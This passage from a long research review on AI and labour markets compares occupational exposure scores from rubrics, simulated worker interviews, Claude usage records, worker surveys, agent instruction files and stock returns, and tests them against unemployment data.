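Eloundou and colleagues then fitted a linear regression of the human-rated scores on the importance ratings of O*NET's ten basic skills and of programming. They rescaled each importance rating to run from 0 to 1:

exposure = constant + Σ coefficient(s) × importance(s)

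| Skill | Coefficient for α | Coefficient for β |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.637 | +0.623 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.153 | +0.470 |
| Writing | +0.368 | +0.467 |
| Active listening | +0.128 | +0.214 |
| Mathematics | −0.127 | +0.161 |
| Speaking | −0.028 | +0.133 |
| Active learning | −0.157 | −0.065 |
| Monitoring | −0.067 | −0.149 |
| Critical thinking | −0.264 | −0.196 |
| Learning strategies | −0.072 | −0.209 |
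| Science | −0.114 | −0.230 |

Raising the importance of programming from its lowest value to its highest, with the other ten skills unchanged, adds 0.62 to an occupation's β score. The same change in critical thinking subtracts 0.20.

The coefficient for mathematics changes sign between the α and β columns. β equals α plus half the share of E2 tasks, so doubling the difference between a skill's two coefficients gives its coefficient for the share of E2 tasks alone. This is +0.58 for mathematics, +0.63 for reading comprehension and −0.03 for programming. In the raters' judgement, then, a chatbot could already help programmers directly in early 2023, while jobs heavy in mathematics would benefit only once someone had connected the model to other software.

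Eloundou and colleagues inferred that occupations requiring science and critical thinking were less likely to be affected by the language models of the time. The negative coefficients do not support such a broad claim, as later correlations for the same skills show.

### Simulating a worker

A rubric produces a label without showing how the rater arrived at it. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to make the reasoning visible by having a language model play a worker in an interview with a labour economist. For each task, the simulation runs as follows:

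1. The model invents a background for the worker, including an employer and years of experience.
2. It describes the task in more detail.
3. It divides the task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes.
4. It reads a sample request to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply, and notes which steps a chatbot of that standard would speed up.
5. It estimates the minutes saved on each step.

Another pass deletes steps that belong to a different task. The researchers run the simulation three times and keep the median saving. A task is highly exposed if the saving is at least 50 per cent, and moderately exposed if it is between 25 and 50 per cent.

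In one example, a computer programmer designs and writes a program that reconciles financial records. Writing the core algorithm takes 45 minutes, of which the chatbot saves 25. Reading the company's existing code also takes 45 minutes, but the chatbot saves only 10. Before irrelevant steps are deleted, the whole task takes 290 minutes, of which the chatbot saves 115, or 40 per cent, so the task is moderately exposed. The chatbot saves at least half the time on only two of the eight steps, writing the algorithm and dividing up the work, and about a third on the two meetings.

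For comparison, Wan and colleagues also scored every task with other economists' update of the 2023 rubric. For example, when restaurant hosts take reservations, the time saved is 80 to 100 per cent under the rubric, since software can handle a booking from start to finish. It is only 0 to 25 per cent in the simulation, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's telephone or waiting list can do little more than draft messages. Overall, 47 per cent of occupations have at least half their tasks moderately or highly exposed in the simulation, compared with 69 per cent under the rubric.

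The simulated minutes are a language model's estimates, not timings of real programmers. The simulation also assumes a chatbot, whereas many current systems are agents that operate a browser and office software. Mouchel and colleagues based their own rubric on such an agent.

### Ten basic skills and programming

The next table gives the simple correlation between each skill's importance and the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed. The last row gives the R-squared from a regression on the skills together.

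| Skill | Moderate or high: rubric | Moderate or high: simulation | High only: rubric | High only: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +0.78 | +0.75 | +0.37 | +0.21 |
| Writing | +0.76 | +0.75 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Active listening | +0.69 | +0.64 | +0.28 | +0.16 |
| Speaking | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Critical thinking | +0.64 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| Active learning | +0.63 | +0.66 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
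| Programming | +0.58 | +0.56 | +0.52 | +0.09 |
| Learning strategies | +0.54 | +0.56 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| Mathematics | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.32 | +0.10 |
| Monitoring | +0.39 | +0.37 | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Science | +0.34 | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| **R-squared** | **0.738** | **0.718** | **0.528** | **0.085** |

At the moderate threshold, the two methods give almost the same results. In both, reading and writing rank highest, science ranks last, and skills account for nearly three quarters of the variation in exposure between occupations. Reading comprehension alone would account for 56 per cent of the simulated variation (0.75 squared), so the other skills add fairly little.

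This result doesn't depend much on how researchers weight the tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, repeated the regression with each task weighted by its estimated share of working time. R-squared fell from 0.721 to 0.684 for the simulation and from 0.736 to 0.697 for the rubric, and the order of the skills hardly changed. However, weighting by time greatly changed the exposure of individual occupations. On the rubric, 37 per cent of an actuary's tasks are highly exposed, but they take up 89 per cent of working time. For massage therapists, the exposed tasks are mostly paperwork and make up 44 per cent of tasks but only 16 per cent of working time.

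### How critical thinking can be both positive and negative

Critical thinking has a correlation of +0.64 with the 2026 rubric scores but a coefficient of −0.196 in the 2023 regression. The sign also reverses for science, active learning, learning strategies and monitoring. The change of rubric is unlikely to be the reason, because the updated scores track the 2023 ones closely (an R-squared of 0.76). The correlation compares jobs that need a lot of critical thinking with jobs that need little, whatever else differs between them, whereas the regression coefficient compares jobs that have the same ratings on all the other skills in the model.

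Four occupations with invented ratings show how the signs can differ. Their exposure equals exactly 0.1 + 0.9 × writing − 0.2 × critical thinking.

| Occupation | Writing | Critical thinking | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Clerk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Surgeon | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Lawyer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The coefficient of critical thinking was set to −0.2, so the surgeon is less exposed than the clerk, who writes just as much. But critical thinking and exposure have a correlation of +0.79 across the four jobs, because the jobs that need more critical thinking mostly need more writing too.

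With two skills measured in standard deviations, the coefficient of critical thinking is

b(C) = (r(C) − r(CW) × r(W)) / (1 − r(CW)²)

where r(C) and r(W) are the correlations of critical thinking and writing with exposure, and r(CW) is the correlation between the two skills. Putting in the rubric's values of 0.64 and 0.76, the coefficient turns negative as soon as r(CW) exceeds 0.84. If r(CW) were 0.90, critical thinking would get −0.23 and writing +0.97. The real regression has eleven skills and is harder to follow by hand, but overlap works in the same way. It also means that a coefficient belongs to one particular list of skills. Without reading and writing in the model, critical thinking would probably pick up part of their association with exposure and turn positive.

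The AI Occupational Exposure index ranks jobs in much the same order as the GPT-4 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, but it adds little to a regression that includes other measures. When Eloundou and colleagues regressed their scores on eight earlier measures of automation and pay, the index had a coefficient of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a simple correlation of 0.86 between the GPT-4 scores and a later version of the index.

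The correlation is more useful for identifying which jobs are exposed, and by that measure jobs heavy in critical thinking are among the more exposed. The negative coefficient is better evidence about what distinguishes a scientist from an office worker who reads and writes as much. Neither result shows that a worker becomes safer by learning to think more critically.

### Where the two methods part

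Raising the threshold to 50 per cent leaves R-squared at 0.528 for the rubric but cuts it to 0.085 for the simulation. Eleven random predictors would explain on average about 1.3 per cent of the variation among 857 occupations, so the skills still predict simulated high exposure, but only weakly. Programming accounts for much of the difference, with a correlation of +0.52 on the rubric and +0.09 in the simulation.

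One possible explanation is that rubric raters infer exposure from the kind of job. A rater who sees "computer programmer" or "analyst" may assume large savings without working through the steps. Because a skill profile largely describes the kind of job, skills would then predict the ratings well even if they predicted real time savings badly. Rai makes a related argument about the GPT-4 scores, which correlate at +0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.83 with one of manual ability. He concludes that the scores are largely another label for cognitive work. The correlations are some evidence for this, but an accurate score would also correlate with cognitive ability, because language models handle text better than physical work.

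Ratings also vary with the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric to three leading models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement on the labels fell as low as 57 per cent. The rubric leaves much open to interpretation, so each model's assumptions can affect its ratings. Models can still rank occupations similarly when they disagree about how exposed those occupations are. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), three models' scores for occupations had pairwise correlations above 0.9. The models might all be roughly right, or they might share stereotypes because they were trained on similar text.

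Wan and colleagues prefer the reading that high exposure is spread thinly across many kinds of occupation. In their simulation, many savings are small because of privacy rules, proprietary software and live interaction. O*NET's basic skills don't record any of these. For example, two jobs can require the same amount of writing even if one involves drafting public brochures and the other involves filling in medical records inside a closed system. If they are right, the simulation results reflect real differences between jobs that are missing from the skill profiles.

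Noise is another possible explanation. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. If the simulation marked one task in 20 as highly exposed at random, an occupation's share of highly exposed tasks would average 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), also about 5 per cent. Occupations would then differ considerably by chance, and no skill could predict the differences. Taking the median of three runs reduces this kind of error but doesn't remove it.

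The weak link between programming and high exposure also counts against the simulation. Software is one of the areas where AI has changed work most, as the example of Spotify's developers suggests. The simulation probably understates programmers' exposure, most likely because it models a chatbot that answers a request and not an agent that works through a whole code base. The rubric looks more accurate for programmers, though the simulation looks more accurate for the restaurant host if the restaurant has not bought booking software.

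### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to run the whole simulation again and correlate the two sets of occupation scores. Predictors can explain only the variation that repeats between runs. If the correlation were 0.1, an R-squared of 0.085 would be close to the most any set of skills could achieve. If it were 0.9, noise could not explain the gap. The occupation scores in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* do well on this kind of test, with an estimated reliability above 0.98, but they come from direct ratings, not simulated interviews.

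Researchers could test whether raters base their scores on the kind of job by giving them identical task descriptions under different job titles. If the score for "prepare a summary of monthly spending" rose when the title changed from caretaker to financial analyst, with the work spelled out in full and unchanged, the title would explain the increase. The human ratings of 2023 already offer a partial check, because most of those raters never saw a title. Writing and programming still had large positive coefficients, so job titles cannot fully explain the pattern, although raters may have inferred the kind of job from an activity's wording.

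Mouchel and colleagues come closest to such an experiment. They had seven models rate all 18,796 O*NET tasks with and without supporting material, which consisted of news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to identify the most time-consuming step. They expected unsupported ratings to rest on a model's prior associations between a task and AI. The material mainly changed the overall level of the exposure ratings and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. This is only mild evidence against the idea that stereotypes determine the ranking, since news articles about AI may repeat the same stereotypes.

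Only timing real workers would show which measure is right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out how to do it:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI)

The measured time runs from when a worker receives a task to when they hand over the result. An auditor who doesn't know which workers had AI checks the results for defects, so that faster but worse work doesn't count as a saving. To separate the explanations, a study would choose pairs of occupations with nearly identical skill profiles but very different simulated scores. If workers in the higher-scoring occupation saved more time, the simulation would have captured something that O*NET's skills leave out; if savings were the same in both, the simulated difference would be an error. Tasks on which the rubric and simulation disagree outright, such as restaurant bookings, would also test the rubric.

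### Jobs that AI could learn by practice

These scores all measure what a language model can do for a worker now or with some added software. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead scores tasks by how easily AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. This method works best when a computer can simulate the setting easily and check the result.

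Language models again did the rating. Tasks that need a body get 0, which rules out 44 per cent of them. The rest get marks from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether anyone can verify the result, whether the setting can be simulated, how varied the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, and whether it leaves a product that someone can inspect. If S is the average mark, the task's score is

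score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

so an average of 5.5 gives 50. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance. Data entry keyers come top with 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations score 0.

Most of the agreement between the index and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 β scores comes from both giving low scores to physical work. Their correlation is 0.912 across all tasks but only 0.379 among tasks that don't need a body. Among those same tasks, the index's correlation with the human-rated β scores is −0.102.

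| Occupations | Exposure to language models | Suitability for reinforcement learning | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators, railway conductors, air traffic controllers | Low | High | Little text, but instruments give immediate feedback on clear outcomes |
| Chief executives, musicians | High | Low | Success is a matter of judgement and the setting is hard to simulate |
| Microbiologists | High | Low | Reports and analysis alongside laboratory work |

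When physical tasks are left out of the comparison, writers, editors and physicists join the group with high exposure to language models and low suitability for reinforcement learning. Writing would therefore probably be a weaker marker of exposure on the reinforcement learning index than on the others. That index is a forecast of where training could succeed, and no one has yet checked it against systems trained for these jobs, so it is not a reason to expect power plant operators to lose work before editors do.

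Other comparisons also show that exposure rankings depend on the technology being measured. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) covers automation more broadly, and its overall exposure score correlates at only 0.22 with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores. The part of its score that concerns language models and similar systems correlates at 0.78 with the GPT-4 scores. A patent-based measure of exposure to robots correlates at 0.05 with the overall score and 0.72 with the part that concerns physical work.

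The split between desk work and physical work may also explain much of the strong result at the moderate threshold. Lawyers and roofers have very different reading and writing ratings, and they would also differ on any reasonable measure of what a chatbot can do. Distinguishing one desk job from another is harder, and probably matters more at the 50 per cent threshold. A regression of exposure on skills that used only tasks done at a desk would show how much of the 0.718 remains.

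## Skill profiles compared with actual AI use and investors' expectations

The exposure scores for language models rest on judgements about what AI could do for a worker. Researchers can now compare skill profiles with actual AI use, using chat records, a national survey and files of instructions that people write for AI agents. People in occupations that need reading, writing and programming use AI more, as the task ratings suggest. But the relationship is weaker than the ratings imply, and workers in the same occupation differ widely in whether they use AI. Skill profiles can also be compared with share prices, which reflect investors' expectations rather than use.

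### How the Anthropic Economic Index matches chats to tasks

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published data on how people use it since February 2025, under the name Anthropic Economic Index. The matching works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic takes a sample of conversations and anonymises them.
2. Claude answers set questions about each transcript, such as whether it concerns work, study or private life, a method that Anthropic (2026) describes in its January report.
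3. A classifier assigns the conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles.
4. The conversation counts towards the occupation that typically performs that task.

An occupation's observed exposure is, in outline, the share of its tasks that already appear in Claude conversations.

Anthropic generally doesn't know a user's job, so if a biologist asks Claude to fix a script, the conversation counts towards programmers' usage. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared usage with a survey of Claude users. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 per cent of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other work.

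A task's share of conversations also differs from the share of workers who use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, break it into three parts:

share of chats ∝ share of all work × share of workers using AI × chats per use

Suppose one task makes up 10 per cent of all work, 20 per cent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one chat. Multiplying these figures gives 2.0 per cent. Another task makes up 1 per cent of work, 60 per cent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes two chats, which gives 1.2 per cent. The first task accounts for more chats, although its workers are a third as likely to use AI.

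The records also cover only one company's products, and they contain nothing about people who don't use them.

### Which skills go with Claude use

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, correlated the importance ratings of O*NET's 35 skills with observed exposure across 744 occupations.

| Skill | Correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.455 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.372 |
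| Writing | +0.369 |
| Active listening | +0.338 |
| Troubleshooting | −0.397 |
| Operations monitoring | −0.404 |
| Operation and control | −0.456 |

The correlations have the same signs as those with the task ratings but are much weaker. Reading comprehension accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in Claude use, compared with about 60 per cent of the variation in moderate or high exposure under the 2026 rubric.

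Part of the reason is that at least half the occupations have an observed exposure of zero. The average is 0.077, and only 67 of 756 occupations score above 0.30. A straight line fits such data poorly, and a roofer gets the same score of zero as an office worker whose tasks don't appear in the records.

The matching probably explains part of the figure for programming as well. A request for code counts towards programmers whoever makes it, so heavy coding by scientists and managers raises the scores of occupations that rate programming as important. The correlation is good evidence that people use Claude for programming, but weaker evidence that those people work in programming jobs.

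### A test of how well models perform each skill

Jadhav and Danve also tested four language models on the skills themselves: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 263 text exercises, three to ten for most skills, and gave every exercise to each model. A reading exercise might involve finding the contradiction between two passages, and a negotiation exercise might involve several parties with conflicting aims. A program marked each answer from 0 to 10, and a skill's score is the average mark multiplied by ten.

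Mathematics scored highest at 73.2, followed by programming at 71.8. The other 33 skills scored between 42.2 and 61.7. Active listening was last, just below reading comprehension (45.5), speaking (48.5) and writing (51.0). Jadhav and Danve conclude that models are worst at the skills most in demand in the jobs that use AI, and call this a "capability-demand inversion".

The marking scheme makes this conclusion hard to accept. The program awarded marks for length, structure and words that signal reasoning, and didn't check whether an answer was correct. A model that found the contradiction and stated it in one sentence could score lower than one that wrote a page and missed it. Hard exercises scored higher on average (61.0) than easy ones (53.2), which Jadhav and Danve attribute to longer answers. The program also gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics and for working code in programming,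 the two skills with the highest scores.

The inversion is a correlation of −0.196, across the 35 skills, between a skill's test score and its correlation with Claude use. Each accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The p-value is 0.26, so if the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. With 35 data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.15, which includes a moderately strong inversion, no relationship, and a weak positive relationship.

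Jadhav and Danve point out that a rank correlation is also negative (−0.300, p = 0.08). But it uses the same 35 points, so it adds little independent support. The points are also not fully independent of one another, because skills such as repairing and troubleshooting tend to occur in the same jobs.

Most of the skills associated with low Claude use are technical. Technical skills averaged 62.1 on the test, compared with about 47 for reading, listening, speaking and writing. But a model can write a long, orderly answer about running a boiler without being able to run one, so the high technical scores are weak evidence of whether those jobs can be automated.

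The study connects the inversion to a finding that 78.7 per cent of Claude interactions help a person rather than replace one. That figure includes feedback loops, in which a person and Claude go back and forth over a result. These loops make up 32.5 per cent of interactions, and counting them as automation would raise the automated share from 21.3 to 53.8 per cent.

### A survey of who uses AI

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers their occupations, so they didn't have to guess them. Each worker then saw the ten O*NET work activities rated most important for their occupation. Workers ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

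AI use was highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87 per cent, and lowest among animal caretakers, at 5 per cent. Bick and colleagues compared these rates with six exposure scores. Three are Eloundou and colleagues' α, β and ζ scores, which give progressively more weight to software built around the language model. The others are the AI Occupational Exposure index, a patent-based score by Webb, and a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock for how well machine learning suits a job.

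| Exposure score | Variation explained: occupations | Variation explained: tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Occupational Exposure index | 52.9% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Webb | 22.8% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues summarise the range for occupations as 5 to 53 per cent, which leaves out the 2018 score.

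The AI Occupational Exposure index, the most successful score, also relies most directly on skill profiles. It predates ChatGPT, yet it explains slightly more than half the differences in AI use between occupations several years later. This is the strongest evidence so far that a skill profile can predict where people will use AI. As with the task ratings, some of its success must come from separating desk work from physical work.

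One of the largest errors is for receptionists. The ζ scores predict that 54 per cent of them use AI, but only 8 per cent do. Medical secretaries, bank tellers and customer service representatives also use it much less than predicted, while chief executives use it much more (80 per cent against a predicted 52). Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold clerical workers back, whereas people with more autonomy can start using AI on their own. O*NET's skill ratings don't record workplace rules, such as whether staff may enter confidential data into a chatbot.

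Other errors look more like noise. The survey found that 61 per cent of construction equipment operators use AI, three times the prediction. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that sample size, a figure of 61 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. Picking the largest gaps also favours occupations where chance pushed the figure up or down.

### Differences between workers in the same job

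AI use is widespread but, in the survey's terms, shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, weighted by number of workers, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only about 40 per cent do at least half use it. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them, and no task has more than 70 per cent.

A score for an occupation can only weakly predict whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains 17.6 per cent of the variation in who uses AI, and the AI Occupational Exposure index explains 8.6 per cent. O*NET gives every worker in an occupation the same profile, so a score based only on those profiles could not explain much more than 17.6 per cent.

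Differences between tasks explain 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI on a particular task. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13 per cent, but accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 per cent. Experience may be one source of that tendency. Among AI users, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Early users may have been keener to begin with, but workers are also more likely to use AI on a given task if their other tasks are suited to it. If workers learn to use AI through experience, adoption within occupations should rise above today's rates.

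The survey's respondents belong to a paid online panel and may be more comfortable with software than other workers, although the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with that of another survey, which recruited people from randomly selected addresses. Respondents may also overlook AI built into other programs.

### When chat records turn purposes into generic activities

Bick and colleagues then compared the survey with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Copilot data came from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 200,000 conversations into O*NET work activities. The next table gives the most common activity in each source, as a share of all AI use.

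| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

O*NET lists editing as an activity for only a few occupations. In other occupations, it is part of a larger task, such as preparing a legal document or writing up research. A classifier that has only the text of a chat labels a request to improve a paragraph as "edit written materials". It may likewise label a manager's chat about reorganising a department as writing or gathering information. Bick and colleagues argue that a few generic activities therefore absorb conversations from many occupations. Ten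 of the 332 activities account for 46 per cent of Claude use and 61 per cent of Copilot use, but 22 per cent of AI use in the survey.

The correlation between the survey's shares and Claude's is 0.34, and the chat sources agree little better with one another (0.08 to 0.38). Grouping the activities into 37 broader ones raises the correlation between the survey and Claude to 0.54, so part of the disagreement comes from fine distinctions between activities. The Claude figures are from a March 2025 release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that use has since become less concentrated, with the ten most common O*NET tasks falling from 24 to 19 per cent of Claude.ai traffic in the three months to February 2026.

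A biologist who uses AI only to edit can't report this in the survey, because editing isn't on the list for biologists. The survey's 0.1 per cent therefore depends on O*NET's categories as much as ChatGPT's 15.1 per cent does, so it isn't a neutral standard. In earlier rounds that covered basic activities, writing came first, which is consistent with OpenAI's records. Chat records may therefore be a reasonable guide to what people do with AI but a poor one to which occupations use it.

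That is a problem for the skill correlations, which depend on assigning use to occupations. The next table compares Jadhav and Danve's exposure figures with the survey for four of the five occupations with the most Claude use.

| Occupation | Observed exposure in Claude data | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.745 | 81% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.701 | 30% |
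| Data entry keyers | 0.671 | 27% |
| Market research analysts | 0.648 | 79% |

The two measures agree on programmers and market researchers but not on clerical work. A shop owner who asks Claude to draft a reply to a complaint may add to the score for customer service representatives. Companies may also run automated customer service on Claude, and the chat records would then show a change in the work that a survey of the remaining representatives would miss.

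### Delegating work to agents

Writing instructions that let an AI agent repeat a job takes more commitment than asking a chatbot for help. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) treats such instructions as evidence that somebody has handed work over. Chatbot and agent use also differ in Anthropic's data. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a single human prompt.

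Lee and colleagues collected 887,568 work-related instruction files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used a language model to convert each file's description and each of about 18,000 O*NET tasks into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A task's score is its average similarity to all the descriptions, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Computer programmers score highest (0.191) and oral surgeons lowest (0.041).

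The scores have a rank correlation of 0.256 with Claude use. They correlate more strongly with Eloundou and colleagues' ζ scores (0.469) and with the index of how easily AI could learn a job by practice (0.562). Lee and colleagues infer that people build agents only where the technology works reliably.

Pay and education have an unusual relationship with delegation. The next table uses the study's regression coefficients to show how much the score changes with a doubling of pay, among occupations with equal ζ scores. For scale, the middle half of occupations score between 0.09 and 0.12.

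| Education usually required | Change in score when pay doubles |
|---|---|
| High school or less | +0.016 |
| Bachelor's degree | +0.025 |
| Master's degree or more | −0.013 |

Delegation therefore rises with pay in most of the labour market but falls among the most educated occupations. The fall remains when Lee and colleagues control for Claude use instead of the ζ scores, so low chat use doesn't explain it. They did not run the same regression with chat use as the outcome, so there is only indirect evidence that chat use follows a different pattern from delegation. Anthropic found that work chats matched to the best-paid third of occupations involve about 1.5 times as many turns as those matched to the lowest-paid third. This would be consistent with highly paid professionals consulting AI at length but delegating less to it, although Anthropic's figures don't separate education from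 pay.

To explain the fall at the top, Lee and colleagues suggest that experts may be unable or unwilling to write down what they do. The mix of occupations is a simpler explanation. Five of the 20 lowest scorers are dentists, surgeons or other doctors, who combine long training and high pay with manual work. The ζ scores partly account for this, but a regression without medical occupations would be a better test.

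The index also measures how closely a file's wording matches a task description, not how many people use the file. A thousand near-copies of a popular programming file would raise the scores of every task described in similar terms, even if nobody ran them. But the general pattern reappeared in a separate collection of about 53,000 files, which makes it less likely to be peculiar to GitHub.

Lee and colleagues also compared their high scorers with the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk. Of the occupations in at least one group, 33% were in both. They call this a sharp difference, but two unrelated groups that each contained half of all occupations would also overlap by a third. Delegation to agents appears to be unrelated to the 2013 scores rather than opposed to them.

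### What a positive sign means in the stock market

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, take their evidence from investors. They measured weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 language models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's use. For each American company they then fitted, over 13 weeks at a time:

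company's return = a + b × growth in AI use + c × market return + error

The company's exposure, b, is positive if, in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast, its shares tend to do better than the market's performance would suggest. Borri and colleagues gave each occupation an average of these exposures based on the industries that employ it, then compared the averages with O*NET ratings.

A positive figure for an occupation therefore means that shares in the industries employing it tend to rise with AI use. It doesn't mean that AI can do the work or that the workers will benefit. A retailer's shares might rise because AI makes its sales staff more productive, lets it employ fewer of them, or brings it more customers. Even a company closely connected with AI can have negative exposure. The chip maker AMD has some of the most negative exposure among large companies.

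With other measures held equal, occupations one standard deviation higher in social skills have market-implied exposure 0.11 standard deviations higher, while those one standard deviation higher in analytical and mathematical work have exposure 0.14 standard deviations lower. A more detailed regression gives coefficients of +0.26 for communication, −0.34 for deductive and inductive reasoning, and −0.27 for using information. These effects are small, and the broad measures explain 2 per cent of the variation in exposure between occupations, compared with 11 per cent for the detailed ones.

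Industry may account for much of the pattern. Retail has the most positive exposure and employs many people to deal with customers, while health has negative exposure and employs many scientists and clinicians. Because occupations in the same industries share stock movements, the 649 occupations are not fully independent observations, and the results are probably less certain than they look. The stock data cover only two years.

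Market-implied exposure has almost no relationship with technical scores. Its correlations with the AI Occupational Exposure index, the GPT-4 task ratings and Webb's patent score are all below 0.08 in absolute value, and the three together explain about 1 per cent of its variation. The scores aren't designed to predict profits, so this doesn't count against them. In the survey, 57 per cent of workers who analyse data for trends use AI to do it, which makes this one of the most AI-assisted tasks in the economy. Investors could know that and still expect little gain for those workers' employers, for instance if every competitor can buy the same tools.

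## Do exposure scores predict unemployment and employment?

Unemployment claims, payrolls and household surveys are more direct evidence than AI use or share prices of whether workers in exposed occupations lose their jobs. Between 2010 and 2020, no single exposure score predicted unemployment well, although a combination of scores fitted it closely. Since late 2022, young workers' employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to language models, and unemployed people from exposed occupations have taken longer to find new jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

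### How far the scores agree

In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested eleven published scores and one simpler measure, the share of an occupation's workers with a bachelor's degree. Five of the scores are Frey and Osborne's probability of computerisation, the estimates by Arntz and colleagues, Felten and colleagues' 2018 measure, the machine learning score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, and O*NET's own rating of how automated a job is. Another three are Webb's patent-based scores for AI, software and robots. The last three, from Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, rate computer use, routine cognitive work and routine manual work.

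These scores rank occupations very differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. The next table shows the differences, using figures from the preprint by Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023).

| Pair of scores | R-squared | Equivalent correlation, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| Median pair | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| Closest pair (Webb's AI and software scores) | 0.494 | 0.70 |

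Some of the correlations are negative. For example, occupations that use computers heavily tend to score low on Webb's software measure. Part of the disagreement is reasonable, since some scores concern robots and others software. But governments and consultancies have used several of these scores for the same purpose, to estimate which jobs are at risk.

Scores made for language models agree more closely, with a correlation of 0.86 in Rai's comparison. But scores that agree can still fail to predict unemployment, so they need to be compared with what happened to workers.

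### Unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020

Most earlier tests used employment figures, as Coelli and Borland did for the Oxford probabilities. Frank, Ahn and Moro instead collected monthly counts of people receiving benefits from every state's unemployment insurance office, broken down by most recent occupation. They combined these with employment data to estimate unemployment risk, the probability that a worker from a given occupation group receives benefits in a given state and month. The data cover about 140,000 combinations of group, state and month.

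| Predictors | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 0.1% |
| Acemoglu and Autor, computer use | 1.3% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree | 1.8% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 10.7% |
| All scores together | 29.1% |
| Baseline: education, O*NET skills, state, year and month | 57.9% |
| Baseline and all scores | 76.2% |

The Oxford probabilities explain almost none of the variation in unemployment, and the relationship is even weaker than in Sampson's comparison with reported automation. The estimates by Arntz and colleagues did best of the single scores, probably because they also use workers' education and income, which are related to unemployment regardless of what machines can do.

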